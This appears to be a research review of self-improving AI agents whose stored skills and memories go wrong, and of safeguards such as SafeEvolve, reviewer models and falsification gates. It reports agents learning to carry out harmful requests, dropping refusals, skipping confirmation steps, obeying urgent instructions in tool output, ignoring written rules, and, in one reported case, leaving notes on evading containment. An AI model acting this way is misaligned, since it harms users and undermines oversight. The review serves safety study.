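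EvoSkill can learn an unsafe skill without an unsafe success because it also learns from failures. The researchers counted a harmful request as a failure if the agent had not carried it out, so a refusal could lead EvoSkill to write a skill for completing the request next time. On Hermes, the rate of completed harmful requests rose from 43.6% without skills to 83.6% with EvoSkill. The researchers chose this scoring to test whether a learning method would preserve harmful behavior, but an evaluator that checks only for completion would have the same effect.

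The study overstates how often such skills would arise in ordinary use. In the threat model, an attacker writes half of the 18 learning tasks but cannot edit the agent's memory. The researchers also used an automated search to find patterns of harm that led to unsafe skills or unsafe later behaviour, and built the episodes around the three that held up. When they replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the final tasks dropped from 13.1% to 1.5%.

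The number and timing of harmful requests also mattered. For Claude Code with AutoSkill and Hermes with its own method, the researchers stopped the agents' learning after zero, three, six or nine harmful tasks. The average rate of harm in the final tasks was 16.0% after none, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine, so most of the increase came from the first three. In another test, harmful requests early in the episode led to harm on 40.7% of the harmless practice tasks, compared with 19.8% when they came late, probably because more tasks came after the unsafe skill was created.

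The 16.0% without harmful requests is much higher than the 1.5% in the other experiment, which averaged all 21 combinations. The 16.0% needs an explanation because, of these figures, it would come closest to measuring harm from an agent's own ordinary learning. Until other researchers reproduce it, the difference between no exposure and three tasks deserves more weight than either figure alone.

### SafeEvolve and its cost

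To reduce this harm, Mao and colleagues propose SafeEvolve, a set of checks that works with any method of writing skills. When the agent writes a skill, one model estimates its risk and marks unsafe passages. A second model can then delete those passages or narrow an overly broad rule, but it cannot add text. The repaired skill replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. During later tasks, the agent prefers useful, low-risk skills and retires a skill after enough harmful outcomes. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, also tests repairs on a few harmless tasks and keeps more of the original workflow.

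A different system from another team, also called *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), combines software updates and retraining to help an agent resist harmful requests and malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files. With the small model Qwen3.5-4B, the refusal rate on AgentHarm, a set of harmful requests, rose from 29.0% to 83.8%. That result doesn't show whether the system prevents an agent from learning harmful shortcuts during ordinary work.

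*Practice Makes Unsafe* tested its checks on OpenClaw with AutoSkill and EvoSkill, and compared them with two existing safety tools, SecureClaw and ClawKeeper. It also included a version that had the same controls but received only information about usefulness. The table converts the paper's percentages into counts out of 150 final tasks.

| Remedy | Unsafe skill retrieved | Harm caused | Task completed |
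|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 32 | 80 |
| Usefulness information only | 46 | 12 | 108 |
| SecureClaw | 37 | 7 | 90 |
| ClawKeeper | 38 | 11 | 89 |
| SafeEvolve | 13 | 6 | 61 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 17 | 8 | 78 |

SafeEvolve had the fewest harmful outcomes, but only one fewer than SecureClaw, which completed 29 more tasks. Its clearest advantage is that the agent rarely retrieved an unsafe skill, which might matter more over a longer run. The version without safety information prevented 20 of the 32 harmful outcomes and completed the most tasks, so better management of skills in general may account for much of the benefit.

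Retiring skills was the part of SafeEvolve that most reduced task completion. When the researchers removed that step, the agent completed 91 tasks instead of 61 and caused harm in eight instead of six. None of the remedies did much to stop OpenClaw from carrying out harmful requests. It carried out 70.4% of them without a remedy and 66.0% with SafeEvolve.

Retiring a skill also depends on someone noticing the harm. In the experiment, a judge knew which harmful outcome to look for in each episode. But a customer who receives an unjustified refund will not report it, so the harm count for the skill behind the refund would stay at zero.

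## What is known from agents in use

When agents are used in practice, their mistakes are usually noticed by people who have to work with the results. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a software team that turned its reviewers' objections into a lasting memory for its coding agents. The team maintained a platform of more than 35 connected services. Aggarwal and Ghalaty both work at Microsoft.

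### From a reviewer's comment to a rule

An agent writes code and goes through a checklist before submitting it, and a human reviewer then comments on the code. If the engineer accepts a comment and thinks the same mistake could happen elsewhere, they add a rule to a text file that every agent reads at the start of each session. For example, one agent set up an internal connection without adding it to a security list. Rule 17 now requires that step for all such connections, and the entry records the reason, the scope and the comment that led to it. A script checks the file's format, but not whether the rules are right. The team sometimes rewrites rules but rarely removes them.

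The file grew from 5 behavioural rules to 18 in three weeks, and the team added none in the fourth and last week. Aggarwal and Ghalaty say that all the rules came from review feedback, but in their breakdown only 7 of the 18 came from human reviewers. Four came from automated review tools, three from errors in live services, and four from what they call self-discovery.

One team tracked nine kinds of mistake, such as closing a shared connection too early, and saw none of them again in 74 "session-exposures" after adding the relevant rules. The team recorded only 11 sessions. It counted every session after it added a rule as an exposure to that rule, so a rule from the first session has ten exposures and a rule from the fifth has six. Only four sessions consisted of writing and submitting code. In the others, the agents reviewed code, investigated incidents or did maintenance, and may have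 had no chance to repeat the mistakes. The paper also doesn't report how often the agents made these mistakes before the team added the rules. An agent that makes a certain mistake in one session out of ten would avoid it for ten sessions 35% of the time even without a rule.

Reviewers reported spending less time on mechanical problems. Only five of the 36 reviews that the researchers classified concerned mechanical correctness or style, but there is no earlier sample to show whether that share had fallen.

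*DeepEdu-F* (2026) reports a larger offline test in which an agent failed 142 of 500 tasks while adding lessons as it went, and 115 of those failures resembled at least one later failure. The offline test treated any sufficiently similar failure as related, while the team looked for exact kinds of mistake. Even so, the contrast suggests that zero recurrences in 11 sessions is a weak basis for predicting what happens over hundreds of tasks.

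The team found one conflict between rules during a code review. Rule 1 required agents to close every resource of a certain type automatically, but Rule 8 prohibited them from closing connections from a shared pool. The team then narrowed Rule 1. The team had written Rule 8 after an agent mistakenly closed a shared connection, which Rule 1 required. If the rules are numbered in the order the team wrote them, the agent may have made the mistake by following an overgeneralized lesson.

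Another rule appears to be wrong as printed. An agent had written a check of the form "not A or not B or not C", which Aggarwal and Ghalaty call always true, and the new rule requires "not A and not B and not C". This is correct if only one of A, B and C can be true at a time, as when they are three possible values of an order's status. But if the check should reject any order that lacks a name, an address or a payment, the agent's original form is correct, and the rule's form would reject only orders that lack all three. The team's full rule may state this limit. If it doesn't, a session in which an agent misapplied the rule would have counted as another session without a recurrence of the original mistake.

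Aggarwal and Ghalaty acknowledge that they had no control group, so they can't establish cause. Their study shows that a working team can run such a process for a month, and that even reviewed rules can be too broad. To measure the benefit, they propose giving the same stream of tasks to agents with and without the rules.

### Notes that agents write for themselves

In other products, the agent decides what to write down. The table compares Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, using each company's description of its own product (for Codex, *Memories*).

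| | Claude Code | Copilot | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent stores | The user's role and preferences, corrections, ongoing work, where to find outside information | Facts about a code repository, with references to the supporting code; users' preferences | Preferences, recurring workflows, project conventions, known pitfalls |
| Default setting | On in local sessions | On for individual plans; organizations must enable it | Off |
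| How to correct or delete notes | Edit or delete plain text files | Owners delete repository facts; users delete their own preferences | Inspect local files, though OpenAI advises against relying on editing them by hand |
| Automatic expiry | None | After 28 days without use | None described |

None of the three developers describes a step where the user approves a note before the agent stores it. Claude Code shows a brief message such as "Saved 2 memories", and the user can open the files. Codex writes its notes in the background after a conversation has been idle for a while, so the user may not be there.

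Claude Code's memory leaves out debugging fixes and anything the agent can work out from the code. This excludes much of what Reflexion stores, probably including many wrong diagnoses. Claude Code does save corrections, but the note can easily leave out when the correction applies. Notes stay in memory until the user or the agent changes them.

To guard against outdated facts, Copilot cites the lines of code that support each fact, and its instructions tell it to check those lines before using the fact. GitHub promises in *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) that "stale or inaccurate context is never used". The design can't guarantee this, because the model that checks the facts can make mistakes, and a lesson can be too broad even if its citation is accurate. Copilot judges for itself whether users' preferences still apply.

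GitHub (2026) tested this safeguard by planting false memories that cited irrelevant or missing code. The agents consistently caught and corrected them. An agent's own mistaken lesson would be harder to catch, since it would probably cite real code that seems to support it.

GitHub also ran the kind of comparison that Aggarwal and Ghalaty lacked. In live use, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on Copilot's review comments rose from 75% to 77% with memory. GitHub reports that both differences were far too large to be chance. This is the best evidence that memory helps a deployed agent on average, although it comes from the company that sells the product. The results are weak evidence about wrong lessons, because these could do damage in some projects while the average rises, and developers can merge code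 without noticing a fault.

OpenAI lets Codex users choose one model to do the work and another to extract notes for the agent's memory. *Codex CLI Memories* (2026), an independent guide, reports that the small model gpt-5.4-mini extracted the notes, so a strong agent could be reading lessons written by a weaker one.

General assistants have similar memories. ChatGPT builds up information from past conversations in the background, and users can review and change a summary of it. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that OpenAI's internal score for how well the memory stays accurate over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. OpenAI warns that the sources ChatGPT lists may not include everything that shaped a response, so users may struggle to find the memory behind a bad one.

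Notes may also stay in memory even when they can be deleted. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) tracked instructions for coding agents in 1,867 public code repositories. Of 247,694 periods in which an instruction was present in a file, 40,355 (16%) ended in deletion. Many of the remaining instructions may still be useful, and people wrote some of them, so the figure doesn't show how many are wrong.

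### Reports of notes that went wrong

*The 5-second answer that was wrong* gives the most detailed account. It describes a deliberate test by a Claude Code user who was working on Apache Sedona, software for analysing large geographic datasets. The user told the agent to save a rule that all spatial joins, which match records by location, should use a particular method of dividing up the data. The rule is true only for nearest-neighbour joins.

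In a new session, the user asked which method to use for a different type of join. With the saved rule, the agent gave the wrong answer in 5 seconds. Without it, the agent read several files and gave the right answer in 103 seconds. The agent with the rule checked the code only by searching for the method's name, which it found in the nearest-neighbour part. A check of cited code like Copilot's could fail in the same way, by confirming that the method exists without checking where it applies.

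The test shows how an overgeneralized lesson can mislead a deployed agent, but nobody used the wrong answer. The agent got the lesson from a rule the user dictated, not from its own experience, and the question asked it to refer to existing project rules. There was one run in each condition, and the author sells a competing memory product.

*The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) describes an agent that wrote its own status file and read it at the start of every session. The file had grown into a log of the agent's corrections. The author thinks that each logged correction made the agent more hesitant in the next session, which led to more corrections. This is a plausible case of self-reinforcing error, but it is one observer's interpretation of one agent. Other developers have posted accounts of assistants that stored a false statement as fact and repeated it days later, but these accounts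 usually lack a comparison run.

Some agents in use have the opposite problem and ignore sound lessons. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that tuned machine-learning systems and had written instructions not to train for 100 epochs (passes through the data), because this had failed before. It tried 100 epochs at least six times anyway, saying each time that the circumstances were different. An agent that never rechecked a failure would be prone to the hot stove effect, in which one bad result leads it to avoid an option that might work later, but six repeats of the same failure are hard to justify as exploration.

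Memory can also be missing. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026), based on months of production coding, describes agents that kept a plan but lost the reasons for it, or proposed building things that already existed. It also describes memory systems that stopped working without anyone noticing. Jayaram and colleagues, whose memory system runs in IBM products, lost more time to silent technical faults, such as a memory-saving step that never ran, than to any problem with the models. They also warn that a model can derive the same wrong guideline repeatedly, so repetition is not good evidence that a lesson is true.

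Some users have found agent memory helpful. *Current state of my Claude Code memory files* (2026) describes a user who had repeatedly asked the agent to combine its changes into one before submitting them, only to have to ask again two days later. Saving corrections helped, though the agent continued to follow only some of them.

Unnamed sources cited by Reuters said that an agent at OpenAI left instructions for escaping the company's internal constraints, apparently for later versions of itself. This is the nearest thing to a report of an unsafe note, and *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* discusses it.

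None of these accounts traces harm to a lesson that an agent drew from its ordinary work. This is weak evidence that such harm is rare, because few people can detect it. Jayaram and colleagues point out that production logs rarely include a reliable verdict on each task. Aident AI, a software vendor, mentions users' reports of wrong answers caused by incomplete notes in its guide *Claude Code Auto Memory Stale or Too Large?*, but cautions that these reports don't prove that memory is to blame in any other case. Some harm would also produce no complaint, as with the simulated customers who were pleased to get refunds they weren't owed.

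### Older models and different memories

Many of the published experiments used models that are well behind those in use in late 2026. The false diagnoses in Reflexion's logs came from GPT-3.5-turbo, and most of the experiments on stored whole attempts used GPT-4o-mini. The broadest safety test included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ten-round comparison by Wang and colleagues used three newer models, all of them open. One of the tests of repeated rewriting included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* used Claude Opus 5.5 to reconstruct comments from project histories, but the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out the tasks.

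The effects are probably not the same size in stronger models. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so with the same evaluator a smaller share of the records in its memory should be wrong. But people tend to give stronger agents harder work, which raises the share again.

Mechanisms that don't depend on the model's skill are more likely to carry over. No model can know from memory alone that a tool has changed since its last use, and a better model doesn't help if the measure of success leaves out the harm. The limited evidence from newer models also gives no reason to expect the problems to disappear. GPT-5.5 still eventually got worse when it managed its own memory, and more capable models were not consistently safer in the tests with handwritten histories.

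Agents in use differ from those in the experiments in their memories as well as their models. In the experiments, agents typically wrote a lesson after each task or batch of tasks, often guided by a score. Claude Code saves people's corrections and Copilot saves facts tied to code, so both probably store fewer guesses about why an attempt failed. Overgeneralized lessons seem a greater risk for them, as in the Sedona test. The published safety results come from memories full of task procedures and may not apply to memories that hold mostly project conventions.

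An operator can learn more from running the same tasks with and without memory, on the model in use, than from any published percentage. Claude Code users can do this by starting a session with automatic notes turned off. As Aident AI observes, if a wrong answer then disappears, the notes were involved, but the user still has to find the faulty line. The comparison needs repeating after a model upgrade because the new model starts with notes that an older one wrote. Anthropic offers a check for instructions written for older models. By default it covers instruction files and skills, and Anthropic does not list automatic notes among them.

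## Trials of checks on what enters and guides memory

Comparing runs with and without memory reveals a bad lesson only after the agent has begun to use it. Some researchers have tried to act earlier, by changing how agents draw lessons from experience and by testing each lesson before the agent stores it. Others leave the memory alone and change how the agent reads it.

### Letting other models write and review the lesson

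In most of the systems described so far, one model does a task, explains the result and stores the explanation. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) study the *self-confirmation trap*, in which an agent makes a mistake and then stores a lesson that endorses it. In their example, an airline doesn't accept travel certificates as payment for booking changes. An agent tries to pay with one, and the system rejects it. The agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order, and it stores advice to reorder them and try again, still with a certificate. Storing an accurate record of the rejected payment would not count as falling into the trap.

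Their remedy, execute-distill-verify, divides the work among three language models:

1. *Execute*: two different models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. *Distill*: a third model compares the four trajectories with the task's rules and the tools' responses. It picks the best attempt, putting compliance with the rules before accuracy and accuracy before speed, and proposes one to three lessons.
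3. *Verify*: the two models that attempted the task review each lesson separately, and the lesson enters memory only if both approve it.

None of the models sees the right answers, and the reviewers judge from the four trajectories without running the task again. The researchers then freeze the memory, and a single model uses it on the test tasks.

The main test was τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, each with written policies. The table shows success rates averaged over the three, first on the tasks that produced the lessons and then on new tasks. The last column shows the share of stored lessons that three annotators, who did not know which method had produced each lesson, judged to be traps.

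| Method | Same tasks | New tasks | Traps among stored lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 76.4% | 76.4% | |
| One model reflects on one attempt | 77.7% | 76.5% | 22% |
| ReasoningBank | 79.0% | 77.9% | 16% |
| ReasoningBank, comparing four attempts by one model | 82.3% | 81.1% | 11% |
| Execute-distill-verify | 86.6% | 85.1% | 5% |

Lessons from plain self-reflection barely helped on new tasks. The trap rates come only from shop tasks on which at least one attempt had failed, so they are weak evidence of how common traps are elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues also don't report how many lessons each method stored, so a method with a 5% trap rate could have stored more traps than one with an 11% rate.

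They also tested whether the traps harmed the agent's performance. They chose new shop tasks for which the agent had retrieved a confirmed trap, then did 60 runs each with the lesson unchanged, removed and corrected. With the lesson unchanged, the agent made the mistake in 30 runs and completed the task in 24. With the lesson removed, it made the mistake in 18 runs and completed the task in 33. With the lesson corrected, it made the mistake in 12 runs and completed the task in 39.

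This is unusually direct evidence that a wrong lesson from an agent's own experience lowers its success. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because the 60 runs include repeats of an unstated number of tasks. The model made 18 mistakes without the lesson, which suggests it was prone to the error anyway. Deleting a wrong lesson removes the bad advice but not that tendency, which may be why correction worked better.

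### Do the reviewers make the same mistakes?

A second reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that different models may share errors, and that models which attempted the task may repeat their misconceptions in the review.

Their data allow a rough test. People labelled a set of proposed lessons as correct or incorrect, and the researchers counted which ones each reviewer approved. They published only percentages, but all of these fit a set of 125 lessons, 100 of them correct:

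| Approval needed from | Correct lessons stored (of 100) | Incorrect lessons stored (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 25 |
| Reviewer A | 90 | 10 |
| Reviewer B | 88 | 8 |
| Both | 82 | 3 |

If the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, both would approve the same incorrect lesson 25 × 10/25 × 8/25 = 3.2 times on average. If their mistakes overlapped as much as possible, they would both approve eight incorrect lessons. They both approved three, which shows no sign of shared errors, although 25 incorrect lessons are too few to rule out a moderate overlap. Requiring both reviewers to approve a lesson also meant losing 18 correct lessons, compared with 10 or 12 for a single reviewer.

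The shop tasks probably favour this kind of review, because the reviewers can compare a lesson with a written policy and with error messages. When there is less evidence to check against, the models may agree on the same wrong reading. If all three misread a web page in the same way, they would produce four similar trajectories, a lesson that fits them and two approvals. The reviewers' prompt also puts the written policy and earlier lessons in the same field, so a false lesson already in memory could be mistaken for part of the policy and influence how the reviewers judge new lessons.

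Using different models also helped less than the design suggests. On the shop tasks, the full method scored 88.6% and the agent without memory scored 82.2%. Using one model in every role lowered the full method's score to between 86.6% and 87.1%, depending on the model, and removing the review lowered it to 87.1%. ReasoningBank, which compared four attempts by one model, reached 86.0%, and adding two reviewers raised that only to 86.4%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from comparing several attempts at the same task. The remaining differences are small, and the researchers do not report how much scores varied between runs.

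Building the memory took 85% more tokens (the units of text that models process) than plain self-reflection. The agent then used 21% fewer tokens on the test tasks than it did without memory, so the method could save tokens overall if the agent does enough similar work.

### Asking one model for its evidence

Keeping a single model and asking it to justify what it writes takes less compute. Du proposed reflection grounding, which makes the agent cite specific episodes for each rule, but the closest trials tested related ideas. In one, Dixit and colleagues' agent had to quote the step that failed, and it solved no more tasks than it did without memory. Citation alone also can't prevent the self-confirmation trap. The airline agent could cite the rejected payment accurately and still blame the order of steps.

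*RSIAgent* (2026), a system that explores new environments and records what it learns, relies on prompt instructions to "make causal claims only when your trajectory and evidence support them" and not to record a failure as a verified success. Before an update takes effect, the agent reviews its whole memory, correcting old advice as well as adding new. This could help when a model is careless, but the model that made the mistake still has to judge it.

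### Testing a lesson before storing it

In *When Should Agents Remember?*, the researchers went on from their four-group diagnostic to a method that uses similar tests to decide what an agent may store. They call it Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution. The agent proposes up to three lessons after each episode and writes each one as a hypothesis $h = (c_h, b_h, e_h, v_h)$. One of their examples concerns booking flights:

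- The *precondition* $c_h$ is that the user asks for a round trip and gives the origin, destination and dates.
- The *behaviour change* $b_h$ is to select "round trip" and fill in both dates before searching.
- The *expected effect* $e_h$ is a search that contains both dates and the right trip type.
- The *verifier* $v_h$ is a program that checks the booking database.

The agent adopts the lesson temporarily and attempts three sets of test tasks, or probes. Eight *target-transfer* probes are tasks on which the lesson should help. Sixteen *falsification* probes test whether the lesson is too broad. They include tasks that barely meet the lesson's precondition, tasks that look similar but don't meet it, and similar tasks the agent has solved before. Sixteen *regression* probes are other tasks the agent already solves. The probes come from the agent's archive, from variations on the original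 episode and from a language model, and the researchers use only tasks the verifier can score reliably.

Let $\Delta_h(x)$ be the change in the agent's score on probe $x$ when it uses the lesson, and let $T$, $F$ and $R$ be the three sets. The method calculates the gain, the share of falsification probes that fail, and the damage to tasks the agent could already do:

$$\hat G = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\Delta_h(x), \qquad \hat D = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\left[-\Delta_h(x)\right]_+$$

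$$\hat P = \frac{\text{probes in } F \text{ where the score drops or the expected effect is missing}}{|F|}$$

The agent stores the lesson only if

$$\hat G \ge 0.03, \qquad \hat P \le 0.05, \qquad \hat D \le 0.01$$

If applied literally, the definition of $\hat P$ would penalise the flight lesson for leaving a one-way booking unchanged, because the search would have no return date. The researchers presumably check the expected effect only where the precondition holds.

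If the gain is large enough but the lesson fails another test, the method looks for a narrower precondition that would exclude the failed probes and keep the good ones. For the best such condition, it adds the share of good probes excluded to the share of failed probes still let in. If this total is low enough, the agent narrows the lesson and tests it again on a new set of probes. It can narrow the lesson only once, and rejects it if the narrowed version fails.

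The earlier calendar lesson about "reschedule" requests went through all of these steps. The method rejected another lesson in the table, which was for the agent to obey urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request.

| Measure | Required | Calendar lesson | Calendar lesson, narrowed | Trust urgent tool messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | at least 3% | 10.4% | 7.6% | positive |
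| Falsification failures | at most 5% | 18.8% (3 of 16) | 0% | 31.2% (5 of 16) |
| Regression damage | at most 1% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| Best separation of good and failed probes (0 is perfect) | low | 0.07 | | 0.31 |
| Decision | | narrow | store | reject |

The calendar lesson failed both tests for harm, but its failures were easy to separate from its successes, so the agent could repair it. No simple condition separated the good and bad uses of the tool-message lesson.

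### How strict the test is

One failure among 16 falsification probes is 6.25%, above the 5% limit, so the default settings require a perfect result on these probes. The regression limit is just as strict when the agent attempts each task once, and chance alone can breach it. Suppose the agent solves each archived task 95% of the time, with or without the lesson. The probability that it solves at least one of the 16 tasks without the lesson but fails the same task with it is 1 − (1 − 0.95 × 0.05)^16, or 54%, so more than half of harmless lessons would fail the check. Repeated runs with matched random seeds, which the researchers use where the environment allows, would reduce the number of harmless lessons that fail.

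Even a perfect result is weak evidence that a lesson is safe to store. The researchers prove that if a lesson passes a stricter version of the test that allows for sampling error, it will, with high probability, meet the three limits on tasks like the probes. Their experiments used simple averages instead. With 16 probes and no failures, their formula gives an upper bound of about 31% on the true failure rate at 95% confidence, even for a single candidate lesson. Getting the bound below 5% would take about 158 probes without a failure. With eight probes, the margin of error for the gain is more than 2, while the largest possible gain is 1. The stricter test would therefore have stored no lessons with the number of probes they used.

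In one run, the method stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that would have been stored if gain were the only test. Those 101 failed an average of 22.8% of their falsification probes. The researchers also report an average failure rate of 1.3% for the 104 stored lessons. Under the default settings that rate would have to be zero, because only lessons with no failures pass, so that run may have used more probes.

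### What the test achieved

The researchers compared their method with others on web tasks (WebArena), everyday apps (AppWorld), customer service, conversations and code. The table includes the strongest competing method that ran on each model. ACE keeps revising a playbook of advice, CER is a method for web browsing, and A-Mem links and updates notes. The last column shows the share of stored lessons the researchers counted as harmful.

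| Model | Method | WebArena | AppWorld | Harmful lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | ACE | 26.4% | 68.2% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Falsification gate | 39.8% | 78.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | CER | 36.7% | 44.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | Falsification gate | 39.2% | 76.6% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | A-Mem | 14.9% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Falsification gate | 38.6% | 74.4% | 4.5% |

The falsification gate's rate of harmful lessons was 3.6%, about half that of the closest competitor, and other methods that stored lessons had rates as high as 20.7%. But a lesson counted as harmful only if it lowered the agent's score on held-out tasks, so one that raised the score by skipping a safeguard would count as harmless. A breakdown by benchmark gives rates from 1.9% for school maths to 13.1% for long conversations. It is unclear which method these rates describe. If they describe the falsification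 gate, 3.6% is too favourable as an overall figure.

The higher task scores probably owe less to the test than the table suggests. The researchers removed one part of the method at a time, using DeepSeek-V3.1:

| Version | AppWorld | Harmful lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.8% | 3.6% |
| No falsification probes | 75.8% | 10.6% |
| No regression probes | 76.9% | 8.1% |
| Lessons as free text, not hypotheses | 72.9% | 11.3% |
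| A language model judges instead of a program | 74.1% | 9.4% |
| No narrowing | 75.4% | 4.4% |

Without falsification probes, the agent still scored 7.6 points higher than with ACE, so something else in the system, or in how the researchers ran it, accounts for most of its lead. Removing the probes had its clearest effect on the number of harmful lessons, which nearly tripled. Using a language model's judgement instead of a program to score tasks had a similar effect, in line with the earlier experiments on weak evaluators.

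The method requires many model calls. Testing three proposed lessons on 40 probes each takes 120 runs with a lesson in place, plus the runs without one. If a run takes ten model calls, those 120 runs take 1,200 calls for a single episode. The researchers report about 78,000 model calls for all their web experiments, which would cover about 65 episodes and leave nothing for the competing methods or the final tests. So the agents either learned from few episodes or skipped some of the testing. An operator whose agent handles thousands of tasks a day would have to choose which lessons to test.

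After the agent stores a lesson, the system also records whether each use has the expected effect, and it stops retrieving lessons that fail too often. Stored lessons missed their expected effects in later use at a rate of 3.1% with this monitoring and 10.6% without it. This suggests that the initial probes miss a fair number of problems.

### Rules for the store itself

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader set of controls called the Stability and Safety-Governed Memory framework. The system would check each update for consistency with existing memories, restrict access to sensitive records and let old memories expire. The paper supports the framework with formal analysis but describes it as a conceptual architecture and reports no trial on working agents.

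The expiry rule shows why a trial would be useful. A memory's relevance falls with the time $\Delta\tau$ since the agent last retrieved it successfully:

$$w = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{\Delta\tau}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ sets how fast memories fade and $\kappa$ sets the shape of the curve. The system removes or archives a memory when $w$ falls below a threshold. This suits outdated facts that nobody uses. But every successful retrieval restarts the decay, so an often-used shortcut would never expire. Copilot's deletion of unused notes has the same limitation.

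### Telling the agent to doubt its memory

The simplest remedy leaves every lesson in memory and adds an instruction about how to use them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, the researchers suspected that agents rely too heavily on past experience, so they told the agents that the memories were "for reference only" and that they must decide independently. They tested this on the coding agent that had stopped refusing requests for malicious code, and on the models that had taken harmful shortcuts when given handwritten histories.

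| Measure | Without memory | With memory | With memory and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused malicious code requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Unsafe shortcut chosen | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

Out of 160 malicious requests, the instruction led to 20 more refusals and 12 fewer successful attacks. It reversed 28% of the drop in refusals, 38% of the rise in successful attacks and 28% of the rise in unsafe shortcuts. That is a good result for one sentence in a prompt, but the agents remained much less safe than they were without memory.

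The memory instruction asks for independent judgement without mentioning safety. The same researchers found a larger effect from a direct warning in a different setting. Six models had to decide whether to adopt software tools that contained hidden malicious code, and the best, Qwen3-235B, refused only 7.3% of the tools. When the prompt told it to assess whether each project was safe and refuse if not, it refused 69.0%. All of the tools were malicious, so this test doesn't show how many safe ones the model would have refused. Similarly, an agent that doubts its memory because of the memory instruction may also ignore good advice.

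Anti-Persistence, which discards guidance after one task, limits how long bad guidance can last but doesn't check whether it is safe.

### What the remedies need

| Remedy | What judges the lesson | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Execute-distill-verify | Two models that read the trajectories and written rules | Four attempts per task, one model to write lessons, two to review them |
| Citing episodes | Whoever reads the citations | Little for the agent, more if people check |
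| Falsification gate | A program that can score tasks reliably | 40 test tasks per lesson |
| "For reference only" | The agent, each time it reads a lesson | One sentence in the prompt |
| Reviewed rules, as in Aggarwal and Ghalaty's team | Engineers | Human time for every rule |

Programs can reliably score work on software tests and databases, but rarely advice or negotiation. Execute-distill-verify requires less than a reliable scoring program, but its reviewers' good results came from a setting with written policies. People can judge almost any lesson, but reviewing each one is slow, and some rules in Aggarwal and Ghalaty's study were too broad even after human review.

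### An unsafe lesson that raises task success

Lessons like the booking agent's habit of skipping the confirmation page are the hardest to catch. Suppose the page sometimes confuses the agent, so skipping it raises the number of target-transfer probes completed from six of eight to seven. This gain of 12.5 percentage points is well above the limit. If the verifier checks only that a booking exists, every other probe will also pass, and the falsification gate will store the lesson with a record of evidence in its favour.

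A better verifier would compare the booking with what the user wanted. Even then, if skipping the page leads to one wrong booking in 100, as in the earlier example, a wrong booking would show up in the 32 falsification and regression probes only 27% of the time. The gate rejected the tool-message shortcut because the benchmark had a program that checked for security violations and the shortcut failed almost a third of the falsification probes.

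Execute-distill-verify has an advantage here if a written rule requires the user's confirmation. The model that proposes lessons ranks compliance above accuracy and speed, so it should choose a slower attempt that follows the rule. The reviewers can also reject a lesson that breaks the rule, however often the shortcut works. A refund policy would likewise let them reject the lesson that refunds bring high ratings. Without such a rule, they would see four trajectories in which the shortcut did no visible harm. Zhu and colleagues don't report separately how their method handled rule-breaking that succeeded.

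The "for reference only" instruction, which needs no rule or verifier, reduced harmful shortcuts. But agents still took them in about half of the cases, in histories that researchers had written to make the harm recognisable.

None of these checks is designed for the agents that became less safe after practice on harmless tasks. Each of their lessons was sound, but their memory as a whole lacked examples of refusal. Storing refusals fills that gap, though it makes agents somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. A gate could also test lessons on harmful requests and count refusals as successes, but it tests lessons one at a time and could miss small effects that add up. If three lessons each make an agent carry out 4 more harmful requests in 100, for a total of 12, a test of one lesson on 16 such requests would miss its effect about half the time.
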